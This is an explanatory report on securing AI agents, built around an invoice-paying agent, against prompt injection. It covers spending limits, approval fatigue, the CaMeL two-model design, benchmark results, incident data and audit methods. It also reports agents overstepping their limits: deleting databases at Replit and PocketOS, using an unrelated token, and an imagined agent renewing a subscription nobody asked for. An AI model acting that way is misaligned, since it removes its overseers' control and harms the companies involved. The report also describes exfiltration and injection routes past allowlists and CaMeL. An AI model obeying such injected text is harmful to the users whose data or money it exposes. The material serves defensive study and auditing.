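*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that hand-written policies are error-prone and that malicious text could lead Progent to relax its own rules. The check on expansions addresses the second problem, but only if the approver rejects harmful changes. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that Progent doesn't stop attacks that only alter an agent's written answers, and that it doesn't yet cover agents that click through graphical interfaces. The next section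 covers designs that track where data came from, which can control some information flows that rules about single calls miss.

### Spending limits

Researchers have published little on spending limits for agents, but the maximum loss under a daily limit is easy to calculate. If an agent can spend at most *D* a day and the company checks its payments every *n* days, the company can lose no more than *nD* before a check. With a daily limit of €20,000 and a check every five working days, it could lose at most €100,000. A limit of €5,000 per payment wouldn't cap the total by itself, because an attacker could send many smaller invoices.

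The bank or the payment tool should enforce the limit, which has to allow for busy periods such as the end of the month. Separate limits for each supplier, based on past invoices, could be tighter than one limit for the whole agent. The company could also schedule payments a few days ahead, as the invoice agent often does, to leave time to cancel a bad one.

### Human approval

Approval works only if people refuse actions that exceed the agent's task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with an AI assistant that sometimes attempted such actions. Participants who decided on each request as it came up approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40.3%.

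Asking people to write permission policies in advance didn't help. Participants who wrote their own policies approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions (66.8%) that still produced a request. In the study's initial sample, they blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who only answered requests. The size of that difference is uncertain because the sample included only 16 policy writers (95% confidence interval about 10 to 40 points).

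The study shows that people approve too readily, but it doesn't show that frequent requests are the reason. Fatigue is a plausible cause, but there is little direct evidence of it with agents. The Frontier Model Forum says the effect of fatigue still needs study and warns that approval steps people click through may create only an "illusion of oversight".

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. An agent that rarely fails may therefore face less scrutiny when it does make a serious error. The paper also describes a model trained to predict people's permission choices, whose high-confidence predictions were 94.4% accurate. Such a model could greatly reduce the number of permission requests, but the study found that people still grant agents too much access, and a model that accurately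 predicts their choices would also grant too much.

The company should require a clerk's approval only for the invoice agent's unusual actions, such as paying a new supplier or exceeding a limit. The approval request should show the clerk the original invoice, the purchase order and the account on file, all taken directly from the company's systems rather than from the agent's summary.

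## Can an agent be designed so that a successful attack does little harm?

If an agent has a narrow job, it can be designed so that a successful attack does little harm. The designer assumes that some injections will fool the model and limits in advance what a fooled model can do. These limits don't depend on recognising an attack, so an attacker gains little by rewording it. But they make the agent less useful, and they offer little protection when an attacker lies about something the agent can learn only from the attacker's own message.

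OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing it can finish before a separate check or person has to decide again. If the invoice agent can pay any account without asking, one email could cause a payment of any size. Designers can lower that maximum by removing capabilities, restricting where data can go, or locking in the agent's steps before it reads outside content.

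### Removing one of three capabilities

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises against giving an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, the combination that made EchoLeak possible. If any one of these is missing, an attacker can't use the agent to steal private data, because the agent has none, never reads the attacker's instructions or can't send the data out. The ability to send information out is usually the easiest to remove, and vendors have mostly fixed such flaws by blocking it. A company that combines tools from several vendors has to do this itself, since no single vendor controls the combination.

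The trifecta concerns only stolen data, but an agent can do harm without leaking any, for example by paying a forged invoice. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) covers both kinds of harm by widening two of Willison's conditions. Under this rule, an agent should do at most two of the following in any one session: process untrustworthy input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, it must be supervised by a person or through another reliable check.

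The invoice agent does all three, so the company would have to give one up.

| What the agent gives up | How the company could arrange it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Suppliers fill in a web form that accepts only numbers, dates and codes | Suppliers must change how they bill, and the agent can't read attachments or answer queries |
| Sensitive systems and private data | The agent copies each invoice into a spreadsheet and can't reach the database or the bank | Staff match the invoices and pay them |
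| Changing things and sending data out | The agent drafts payments and replies, and the clerk releases each one | The clerk has to check every payment |

A weaker version of the first option would accept email only from known suppliers. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. A supplier is harder to trust than a close friend, since it has a financial interest in what the agent does and a thief may have taken over its mailbox.

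The third option depends on the clerk paying attention. In an Anthropic study that Willison describes, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command that researchers had slipped into a coding session. Meta acknowledges that a design can follow its rule and still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

An agent without an email tool can still leak data if it has a payment tool, because a payment carries a reference that the recipient can read. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated attack that gets a banking agent to put a private detail about the user in that field.

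### Restricting where data can go

A company can run the agent in a sandbox and limit which outside addresses it can contact. Both restrictions still apply when the agent runs code it wrote itself. OpenAI warns that the harness doesn't provide this isolation automatically, and an agent with a command shell and unrestricted outgoing traffic can bypass controls placed elsewhere.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that answers questions by querying databases and writing Python code to analyse the results. It finds that sandboxing the code doesn't make the agent less useful. But sandboxing doesn't stop the agent from revealing data in the answers and charts it is supposed to produce.

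ChatGPT has an optional Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary accounts in June 2026. It restricts the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. According to OpenAI's description, which Willison quotes, injected text can still reach the model and affect its answers. OpenAI's head of security recommends the mode only for people at higher risk, because it removes some functions.

Researchers have repeatedly found gaps in such rules.

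| Product | What the rule allowed | How data could still leave |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Images from approved domains | One approved domain had expired, and the researchers registered it |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | Browsing to approved domains | The default list included a public service where anyone can record incoming requests |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Traffic to approved domains, including Anthropic's own | The agent could upload files to an attacker's Anthropic account |
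| Claude chat, July 2026 | Links from the user, from search results or on pages already fetched | The agent's choice of links revealed the user's name, city and employer |

Salesforce corrected its list of approved addresses, and Anthropic stopped Claude chat from following links on fetched pages. In the first three cases, the software enforced the list correctly, but an outsider could read what arrived at an approved address. The invoice agent has the same problem with its bank. It must be able to contact the payment system, but a thief can have an account too, so the company must limit which accounts the agent can pay as well as which addresses it can contact.

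### Fixing the plan first

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Four of the patterns are fairly simple, and the examples here adapt them to invoices.

| Pattern | Example | What an attacker's text can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns the clerk's request into one of a few fixed operations and never sees the result | Nothing, if it arrives in a supplier's email | Developers must foresee every request |
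| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before opening any email | Change the values in those calls, such as an amount | The agent can't add a step when it finds something unexpected |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each invoice and may return only a number or a yes or no | Distort the result for that invoice | The work must divide into independent pieces |
| Context minimisation | A supplier asks when it will be paid; software deletes the question once the model has turned it into a database query | Influence the query, but not the wording of the reply | The reply can't respond to details in the question |

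If an agent plans its steps before it reads untrusted text, an injection in that text can't change which steps it takes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to the boss. Text hidden in a calendar entry can't add a second email to the plan, but it can rewrite the message that the boss receives. The protection also depends on which tools the plan includes. If a file assistant's plan includes general commands for finding and moving files, an injection could use them to copy sensitive files to a public network drive.

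A fixed plan can also prevent harm when there is no attacker. OpenAI imagines an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to sign a contract. An agent whose plan is to match and pay one invoice has no step for renewing a subscription.

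Map-reduce gives stronger protection. In the paper's example, an agent looks for this month's invoices among many files and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly included, but its author could also have got a file included by sending a real invoice.

### CaMeL, step by step

The other two patterns divide the work between two models. Willison proposed the basic version in 2023. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that Google DeepMind's researchers found in it. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined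 model has to read the notes, so text planted there can make it return the attacker's address. The agent then sends the document to the attacker, even though the privileged model's plan was correct.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a way to catch this. Suppose the clerk asks the invoice agent to pay the furniture supplier's new invoice if it matches a purchase order. The first model might write this program:

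```
email   = get_invoice_email("furniture supplier")
invoice = ask_reader("Find the order number and amount", email)
order   = get_purchase_order(invoice.order_number)
if invoice.amount == order.amount:
    schedule_payment(order.supplier, order.amount)
```

1. **Plan.** The first model writes the program from the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools. It hasn't seen the email and never will.
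2. **Fetch.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the email.
3. **Read.** The interpreter passes the email to the second model, which has no tools and must return an order number and an amount in a set format.
4. **Track.** The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its tags, so the order number counts as untrusted because the email does.
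5. **Check.** Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy written in ordinary code. The payment policy might require that the order belongs to the furniture supplier, is unpaid and leads to the account on file. If a call fails the check, the interpreter blocks it or asks the clerk.

A hidden instruction to pay a stranger would reach only the second model, which can't pay anyone. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection can only alter the value stored in a variable. Here it could insert another supplier's order number, and the policy would then have to catch the mismatch.

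The arrangement also improves privacy because the company that provides the planning model never sees the emails. A smaller model on the user's own machine could read them.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a bank and a travel service, and pairs 97 ordinary tasks with 35 attacker goals. Ma and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 57 tasks outside the office workspace, which gave 389 combinations of a task and an attack. They tried a fixed attack and then an adaptive one, in which a program had six rounds to improve the attack's wording and was told only whether each attempt had succeeded. Each cell of this table gives the figure without CaMeL, then the figure with it.

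| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% → 26.3% | 58.6% → 0.0% | 52.4% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% → 28.1% | 50.4% → 0.3% | 34.7% → 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% → 38.6% | 22.6% → 0.8% | 16.5% → 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% → 52.6% | 6.9% → 1.8% | 8.7% → 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% → 40.4% | 0.3% → 0.3% | 1.8% → 0.5% |

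Adapting the attack barely raised its success rate against CaMeL, but the same method raised it from 0.0% to 28.0% against one filter, PIGuard, on GPT-4o-mini. New wording can make an instruction look harmless to a filter, but it doesn't change where a value came from, which CaMeL tracks. The few attacks that got past CaMeL were all in the travel tasks, not in banking or Slack.

However, the average share of ordinary tasks completed across the five models fell from 73% to 37%. Claude Haiku 4.5 already resisted nearly all of these attacks, so its measured gain in security was very small, while its task completion fell by 30 points.

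CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less when the underlying model is stronger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One of the researchers also worked on the original CaMeL.

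A less restrictive design may keep more of the benefit. ROPE blocks a tool call if a sensitive value in it came from untrusted content, but doesn't require a complete program in advance. In the AutoDojo tests, an agent using GPT-5.4-mini with ROPE completed 66.7% of ordinary tasks, and adaptive attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time, the same rate as against CaMeL. On GPT-4o-mini, ROPE let through 6.4% of the fixed attacks, while CaMeL let through none. Some researchers helped develop both ROPE and AutoDojo, so a test by another group would be stronger evidence.

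### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL's basic guarantee is that untrusted text can't add a step to the plan, but the text can still affect which of the planned branches the agent takes. For instance, a false amount in the invoice could make the comparison fail and stop a legitimate payment.

Protecting the data as well requires policies. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) provides a computer-checked proof for a small example in which an agent handles private notes and a public email. If any of the quarantined model's input was private, the interpreter marks the model's output as private and refuses to send it. An outsider then learns nothing about the notes, however the model behaves. The proof no longer holds if the outsider can see the contents of refused requests, although seeing the name of the refused tool is harmless. If the invoice agent's software automatically notifies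 a supplier that a message was blocked, the notification shouldn't quote the message.

The guarantee also depends on everything the planner reads being trustworthy. That includes tool descriptions, so a malicious description of the kind Invariant Labs demonstrated would reach the planner directly. A supplier's text would also reach the planner if a clerk pasted it into a request.

Delegation between agents can also let an attack succeed. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. The first two agents safely handled planted text in the applicant database as data. But the second agent included the summary, which carried the planted text, in its instructions to the third. The third agent's planner treated those instructions as a trusted request, and the agent emailed the applicants' details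 to an outsider.

The researchers fixed this by giving each agent separate channels for instructions and data. An interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. None of these agents had data policies, so the figures show only whether an attacker could change the agents' steps.

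### Lies in the right place

The most serious gap is false information in content that the plan expects. The invoice agent must get some facts from the supplier, such as what it delivered and why it added a delivery charge. If the supplier lies about the charge, the second model extracts the lie and the interpreter labels it, both correctly, and the payment may still satisfy every policy.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same limit in a tool that screens CVs. A malicious CV can't affect how the tool treats other candidates, but it can make the model that reads it overstate the candidate's years of experience. In an email assistant, an injection could alter a draft reply or hide private information in it, and the planner would send the draft without seeing it.

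A stricter policy helps only where the company has its own record to check the claim against. Otherwise, the company faces the dilemma that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian described for claimed approvals. This problem comes up often in ordinary work. In 36 of the 57 AgentDojo tasks that Ma and colleagues used, the user named the action but left some detail to outside content, for example by asking the agent to pay the bill in a certain file.

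### Is the loss of usefulness worth it?

Critics' first objection is that these designs handle open-ended work poorly. An agent asked to do everything on an online to-do list can't write its program before reading the list. AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, reported that agents with CaMeL completed no tasks and that no attacks on them succeeded, which is the same result an agent that did nothing would get.

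Defenders reply that requests which leave the choice of action to outside content are the most dangerous to automate. When GPT-4o-mini ran without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of the AgentDojo cases with such requests, and in 43.3% of those where the request specified everything. The first group had only 24 cases, but its higher rate makes sense because an attacker's instruction looks much like the content the user asked the agent to follow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably secured with current models, so they conclude that developers should build agents for particular jobs.

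Some of the lost usefulness comes from missing documentation. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs an exact description of its format. Peters-Gill and colleagues added these descriptions to their tools and consider this a modest, one-time task for a company. Speed is harder to recover. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add reminders to the prompt.

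Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The original CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden, and Willison, after two decades in application security, doubts that ordinary users can manage it. Policies that are too strict would add to approval fatigue. Willison hopes that well-chosen default policies will help. The problem is smaller for a company's single invoice agent than for a personal assistant that might do anything, because the company's security staff can write and test a few payment rules.

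Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect this way. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the two-model design to them. It restricts when the planner can call the quarantined model and adds redundant checks instead of data policies. Separating the models doesn't by itself stop an attacker from manipulating the data that passes between them.

Another objection is that better models and detectors may make such designs unnecessary. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the multi-agent tests without CaMeL. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which relies on a classifier, the default in most Claude Code plans after a test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation and still prefers to keep dangerous data and tools out of an agent's reach. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the particular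 attacks in the benchmark. Successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 rose sharply when Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker, which supports their caution.

The clearest examples of this approach in widely used products are traffic limits, such as Lockdown Mode and the rules on which links Claude may open. The Frontier Model Forum includes CaMeL among the controls developers have devised, but the 2026 evaluations tested it on simulated tasks. The Forum recommends combining fixed limits with detectors, because fixed limits alone may reduce an agent's usefulness too much.

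A fixed plan suits the invoice agent better than most agents, because nearly every invoice goes through the same steps. The company could use one program for invoices that match an open order and send everything else to the clerk, including new suppliers, disputed charges and requests to change a bank account. An attacker could still add to the clerk's workload, but the agent would have no planned step for paying a new account.

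## How often have these weaknesses caused harm outside tests?

Most publicly known incidents in which AI agents caused harm were accidents. Most demonstrations by researchers use prompt injection, but it accounts for very few of the known incidents in ordinary use. Nobody can calculate a rate from the known incidents, because nobody knows how many agents are in use or how many incidents companies don't disclose.

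The published figures cover four kinds of event. In an attempt, someone plants malicious text where an agent might read it. In a compromise, a deployed agent acts on that text. In a demonstration, researchers carry out an attack to show that it works. An accident involves no attacker.

### OWASP's incident data

Before 2026, OWASP ranked the risks on its language-model list by practitioners' judgement alone. For the August edition, it also collected records of 7,714 incidents. According to ReversingLabs, which sells software security products, the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. The project built automated classifiers to read the records, and 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to sort. Practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders gave the votes more weight because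 one unusual year of data could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of specialists.

The word "incident" is misleading here because not all 6,639 records are cases of harm. Some come from vulnerability databases, which list known software flaws whether or not an attacker ever used them. EchoLeak, for example, has an entry in such databases, although there was no evidence of malicious use. ReversingLabs doesn't say how many records came from each kind of database.

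Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and Invicti reports a clear match between the votes and the incidents for this risk. Data and model poisoning slipped from fourth to fifth. Improper output handling fell furthest, from fifth to tenth, even though OWASP had widened the entry to include software that automatically fetches links in a model's output. A rank only compares one risk with the others, so the fall doesn't show that output flaws have become rarer.

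Prompt injection stayed first in OWASP's top ten, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the list on incidents alone. Misinformation, OWASP's term for convincing but false output, can occur without an attacker. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top on incidents, and it rose from ninth to seventh overall.

The weighting of 75% for votes and 25% for incidents doesn't fully explain why injection stayed first. Injection ranked first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, so a weighted average of the two ranks would have been at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Sensitive information disclosure, on which Invicti says the votes and incidents fully agreed, would have averaged about 2 and taken first place. OWASP probably combined scores instead of ranks, which would give more weight to a large lead among voters. Invicti says injection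 kept its place mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the low incident count, a "defense effect".

Some of the people and companies behind the list have a commercial interest in it. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Steve Wilson, who co-led the project, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. In September, OWASP (2026) announced four new sponsors, including companies that sell AI security. These ties matter more for the practitioners' vote than for the incident data. They don't discredit the data, which ranked injection lower than the practitioners did.

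### Demonstrations and accidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) separates researchers' demonstrations from incidents in ordinary use. It includes 199 incidents involving agents, and two people labelled each with the root cause that fitted best. The table covers the two largest groups, which together contain 161 of the incidents.

| | Total | With an attacker | Prompt injection |
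|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated attacks | 89 | 88 | 76 |
| Incidents in the wild | 72 | At most 10 | 2 |

Most of the 76 injection demonstrations targeted products already on the market. They exposed data in 44 cases and made unauthorised changes to systems in 27. Outside demonstrations, harm came mostly from agents' own decisions, as in the database deletions at a Replit customer and at PocketOS.

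The labels are limited because the two labellers worked from summaries of the reports, and the person who checked a random sample of 30, and agreed with every label, was a co-author of the study. A larger problem is that a successful injection may go unreported because nothing looks wrong, while a company is unlikely to miss a deleted database and can often see which agent deleted it. The two injections are therefore a share of only the incidents that people noticed and reported, and the true share could be higher.

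*The Agent Incident Registry*, by Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) at the software company Anaconda, catalogues 487 agent-related events disclosed since 2022. In 336 of the records, a generative AI agent took some action, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the 24% as the risk of using an agent. Demonstrations rarely harm anyone, so adding a hundred more demonstrations to the registry would lower the percentage without making any agent safer.

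### Attempts on websites and in email

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, the public web archive. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. Many of the real injections were pranks, requests for AI agents to stay away, or attempts to get assistants to recommend a business. A small number were meant to steal data or destroy files, and Google found little sophistication in them.

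The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of pages behind that percentage, so the increase could be 32 pages or 3,200. The scan also left out most social media and would have missed attacks with unfamiliar wording. Its main limitation is that it measured only what people had posted, so it couldn't show whether any agent had obeyed. Google sells AI models and security services, but its finding that most attacks were crude does little to promote either.

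Counting injections by searching pages for signs of them can produce false matches. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) added 3,346 page snapshots from Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue internet-connected computers, to a sample from Common Crawl. Each snapshot matched at least one sign of injection, but the researchers treated the matches only as candidates until they had checked them.

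Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes twelve cases found on live websites, including hidden instructions for agents to send $5,000 to an attacker or delete a database. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks and contributes to OWASP's list. Unit 42 says attackers have "actively weaponized" indirect injection. One case was a scam page, first reported in December 2025, designed to get an AI system to approve its advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked against a deployed system.

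Unit 42 also rates severity by what the attacker wanted, because it has little information on which attacks succeed. A crude hidden instruction to delete a database is therefore rated "critical" even if no agent has acted on it. A company that reads about critical detections should check whether the attacks had any effect.

An attempted attack can also be reported as a loss when others retell it. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, says that two such campaigns caused financial losses. An AI system wrote that entry's summary, which names no victim and gives no amount, and the OECD says the monitor's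 contents don't represent its official views. Because no victim or payment is known, it is safer to count the campaigns as attempts.

Criminals have begun selling tools for these attacks. *Notes from Underground*, by Proofpoint, which sells email security, describes advertisements on closed forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that contain injections. The invoice agent receives most of its work through emails and PDFs, so the company should take the advertisements seriously. But they don't prove that the tools work, and Proofpoint doubted that an agent would process one sample PDF as its maker intended. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, wrote in November that Proofpoint had not established that criminals were widely using these attacks.

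The security vendor ESET also found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets, according to Palmer (2026) in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*. This again measures what attackers offer, so the number of victims could have grown faster or more slowly.

### Why are there so few injections on record?

OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, is that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible because defences lower attack success rates in tests, and vendors often fix a flaw before criminals use it, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

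However, the low count isn't itself evidence that defences work, because it would be just as low if nobody had attacked. The 76 injection demonstrations show that researchers keep getting past the defences of real products. OWASP could still be right, because researchers may be more skilled and patient than most criminals, and their failed attempts rarely become public. But defences that so many researchers have beaten are unlikely to be the only thing keeping criminals out. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If so, any effect of defences must come mainly from limits outside the model.

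There may be few capable attackers so far. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well, although it calls this speculation. Google and Unit 42 both looked for attacks and found many crude or experimental ones, which also suggests that capable attackers are few. Attempts do appear where they are easy and profitable. Microsoft, for example, found 31 companies planting recommendations in AI assistants' memories. If a lack of attackers explains the low count, the count could rise quickly as agents gain access to more money. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication.

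Victims may also fail to notice an attack, particularly one that changes a payment amount only slightly. Even a clerk who questioned the payment might blame a model error, unless the company had kept the exact text the agent read. Many small losses and data leaks could go undetected this way, but this is a poor explanation for the absence of large thefts.

Databases may also record an injection's effect instead of its cause. If planted text makes the invoice agent email bank details to a stranger, the database might list the case under sensitive information disclosure. OWASP's list makes this easy because it has separate entries for attack methods, such as injection, and for results, such as disclosure.

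*Replication of Agentic Security Events* gives some support to this idea. Its labellers looked for root causes, and the most common was "untrusted instruction", the cause behind prompt injection, with 82 of the 199 incidents (41%). But most of those were demonstrations. Among the 72 incidents in the wild, the same method found only two injections. Differences in labelling therefore can't explain the whole shortage of injections in the wild, unless many of the original reports left out the planted text.

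Practitioners may instead overestimate the risk. They see many striking demonstrations, and some of them sell defences. They also ranked misinformation far below its place in the incident data, which suggests that security specialists pay more attention to failures that involve an attacker. But Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, points out that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents reflect harm that has already happened. A practitioner can reasonably rank injection first because of the damage it could do in the future.

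Of these explanations, a shortage of capable attackers has the most direct support, because several publishers searched for attacks and found little evidence of skilled ones. But they searched only places they could see, so their counts would not include a careful criminal who sends one private email to one company.

### Data that would tell the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Each predicts something that researchers could check.

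| Explanation | Findings that would support it |
|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Providers' logs show many serious attempts that failed, and similar agents with weaker protection suffer more compromises |
| Few people attack agents | Unprotected decoy agents receive few serious attempts |
| Victims don't notice | Investigators examine the full logs of randomly chosen agents and find compromises that nobody had reported |
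| Databases record the effect | Reviewers trace known incidents back to what the agent read, and many turn out to be injections |
| Practitioners overestimate the risk | Serious attempts are common, but even weakly protected agents seldom cause losses |

Decoys would be especially useful. A decoy invoice agent could have a public email address, fake supplier records and a payment tool that moves no money. It would have no defences, so defences couldn't explain a lack of serious attacks on it. Researchers would still learn little from it about attackers who choose their targets carefully, because those attackers might never find it or might recognise it as a decoy.

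The other checks depend on records that companies rarely share. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) finds that no standard exists for reporting security incidents involving AI agents, and sets out what these reports should contain. An incident report would be much more useful if it recorded what text the agent read, who wrote it, and which tools the agent called and with what permissions. Researchers would also need to know how many agents were running and how much outside material they read.

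Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn their national response team when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Constantin points out that the law covers products, not the way a company deploys an agent. If an agent paid a forged invoice because the company had let it pay any account, the manufacturer might have no product vulnerability to report.

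## What should an auditor test?

An auditor should test whether the limits around an agent hold after an attack on its model succeeds, and whether they held throughout the audit period. Testing only how well the model resists attacks would miss most of the controls that protect the company's money. For the invoice agent, the auditor can list what the agent reads, uses and writes to, trace where a stranger's text can go, test the controls along that path and then check the logs.

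Version 1 of OWASP's AI Testing Guide (2025), released on 26 November 2025, is intended for auditors, among others. The guide's 32 tests cover the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. OWASP's *AI security testing*, part of a separate project called the AI Exchange, has a more detailed procedure for testing agents. Both guides are voluntary.

### Permission and a safe place to test

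Planting instructions in a company's email without its permission is an attack, and any unauthorised testing can be a crime. A written authorisation should name the systems, accounts and dates covered, and the person who can halt the tests. It should also set out what testers should do if they find real confidential data. The company can authorise tests of its own systems but not of its bank's or its model provider's, so the auditor has to check those firms' terms or ask them.

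OWASP recommends testing with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live system. A test on the live invoice agent could pay out real money, so the auditor needs an isolated copy with the same settings. In this copy, a stand-in for the bank records payment orders without moving money, a test mailbox catches every outgoing message, and the suppliers are invented.

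The auditor can make leaks easy to spot by adding marker records, such as a fictitious supplier whose bank details exist nowhere else. If those details appear in an outgoing email or web request, confidentiality has failed, and the auditor knows which record leaked. The auditor should list every marker and confirm afterwards that the company has removed them all, including copies in the agent's memory. A test instruction left behind could mislead the agent months later.

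The copy may also differ from the live system, perhaps because someone relaxed a rule to get the copy running. The auditor should compare the two configurations and export the permissions from the live system. The export needs only read access.

### Listing what the agent has

The company will probably have a diagram showing the invoice agent's inbox, supplier database, retrieval store and bank connection. The auditor should use the systems themselves to list what the agent connects to, then investigate every difference from the diagram.

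| Part | Where to find the real list | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Mailbox rules; the harness's record of what entered the context | Who can write each piece of text? |
| Tools | Harness settings; every tool name in the period's logs | Did the agent use a tool that isn't on the diagram? |
| Stores | Settings of the database, retrieval store and memory | Who can change an entry, and how long does it last? |
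| Credentials | The company's login system; a search of every file the agent can read | Can the agent reach a token meant for something else? |
| Outputs | Mail, network and database logs | Which systems received the model's text? |

Auditors need to search for credentials because official lists leave out forgotten ones. The coding agent at PocketOS used a token from an unrelated file, and an inventory based on the agent's settings would not have included it.

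The list should also name who runs each control. The Frontier Model Forum makes model developers responsible for training models to resist injection. It expects deployers, the organisations that use the agents, to handle isolation, least privilege, monitoring and, where appropriate, audit logs. The auditor should look for controls that each party believes the other is running. For example, the deployer may assume that the developer screens attachments, when the developer screens only text.

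### Where a stranger's text can go

For each input, the auditor asks who can write it and what it could eventually influence. Part of the result for the invoice agent might look like this.

| Text | Who can write it | Where it can go | Worst result to test for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails and attachments | Anyone with the invoicing address | Context, saved notes, database queries, payment orders, daily summary | Payment to an account that isn't on file |
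| Contact details in supplier records | Any supplier, through a web form | Context, whenever the agent looks up that supplier | Confidential records sent to a false address |
| Contracts and payment rules | Finance staff, and anyone else who can upload to the shared folder | Context, through the retrieval store | Payment without a purchase order |
| The agent's notes | The agent, after reading suppliers' emails | Context in later sessions | A false claim that outlives the email it came from |
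| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool | Context, from the start of every session | Misuse of a different tool |

The auditor should then work backwards from the most serious actions, tracing each value to its source. For example, a payment order contains a supplier, an account, an amount and a date. The account may come from a protected record and the date from the payment terms printed on the invoice. In that case, suppliers can influence when the company pays them, even though the diagram doesn't show that route.

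There may be too many routes to test equally. OWASP suggests prioritizing problems where the agent acts without supervision, the effect lasts into later sessions or spreads to other agents, or nobody can reverse the result. Payments and memory therefore deserve the most tests. The auditor should still record any untested routes, because OWASP treats gaps in coverage as findings.

### Design and operation

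Auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operation. A well-designed control would prevent or catch the problem if it worked as intended. Auditors need separate evidence to determine whether it did work as intended throughout the year.

If the payment tool is allowed to pay only accounts on file, the auditor can test the design of that rule by reading the code and sending the tool an order to pay some other account. But if an engineer had switched the rule off for nine days in March to clear a backlog, a test in November would still pass. The auditor could find the gap only in the change history, and could then examine every payment from those nine days.

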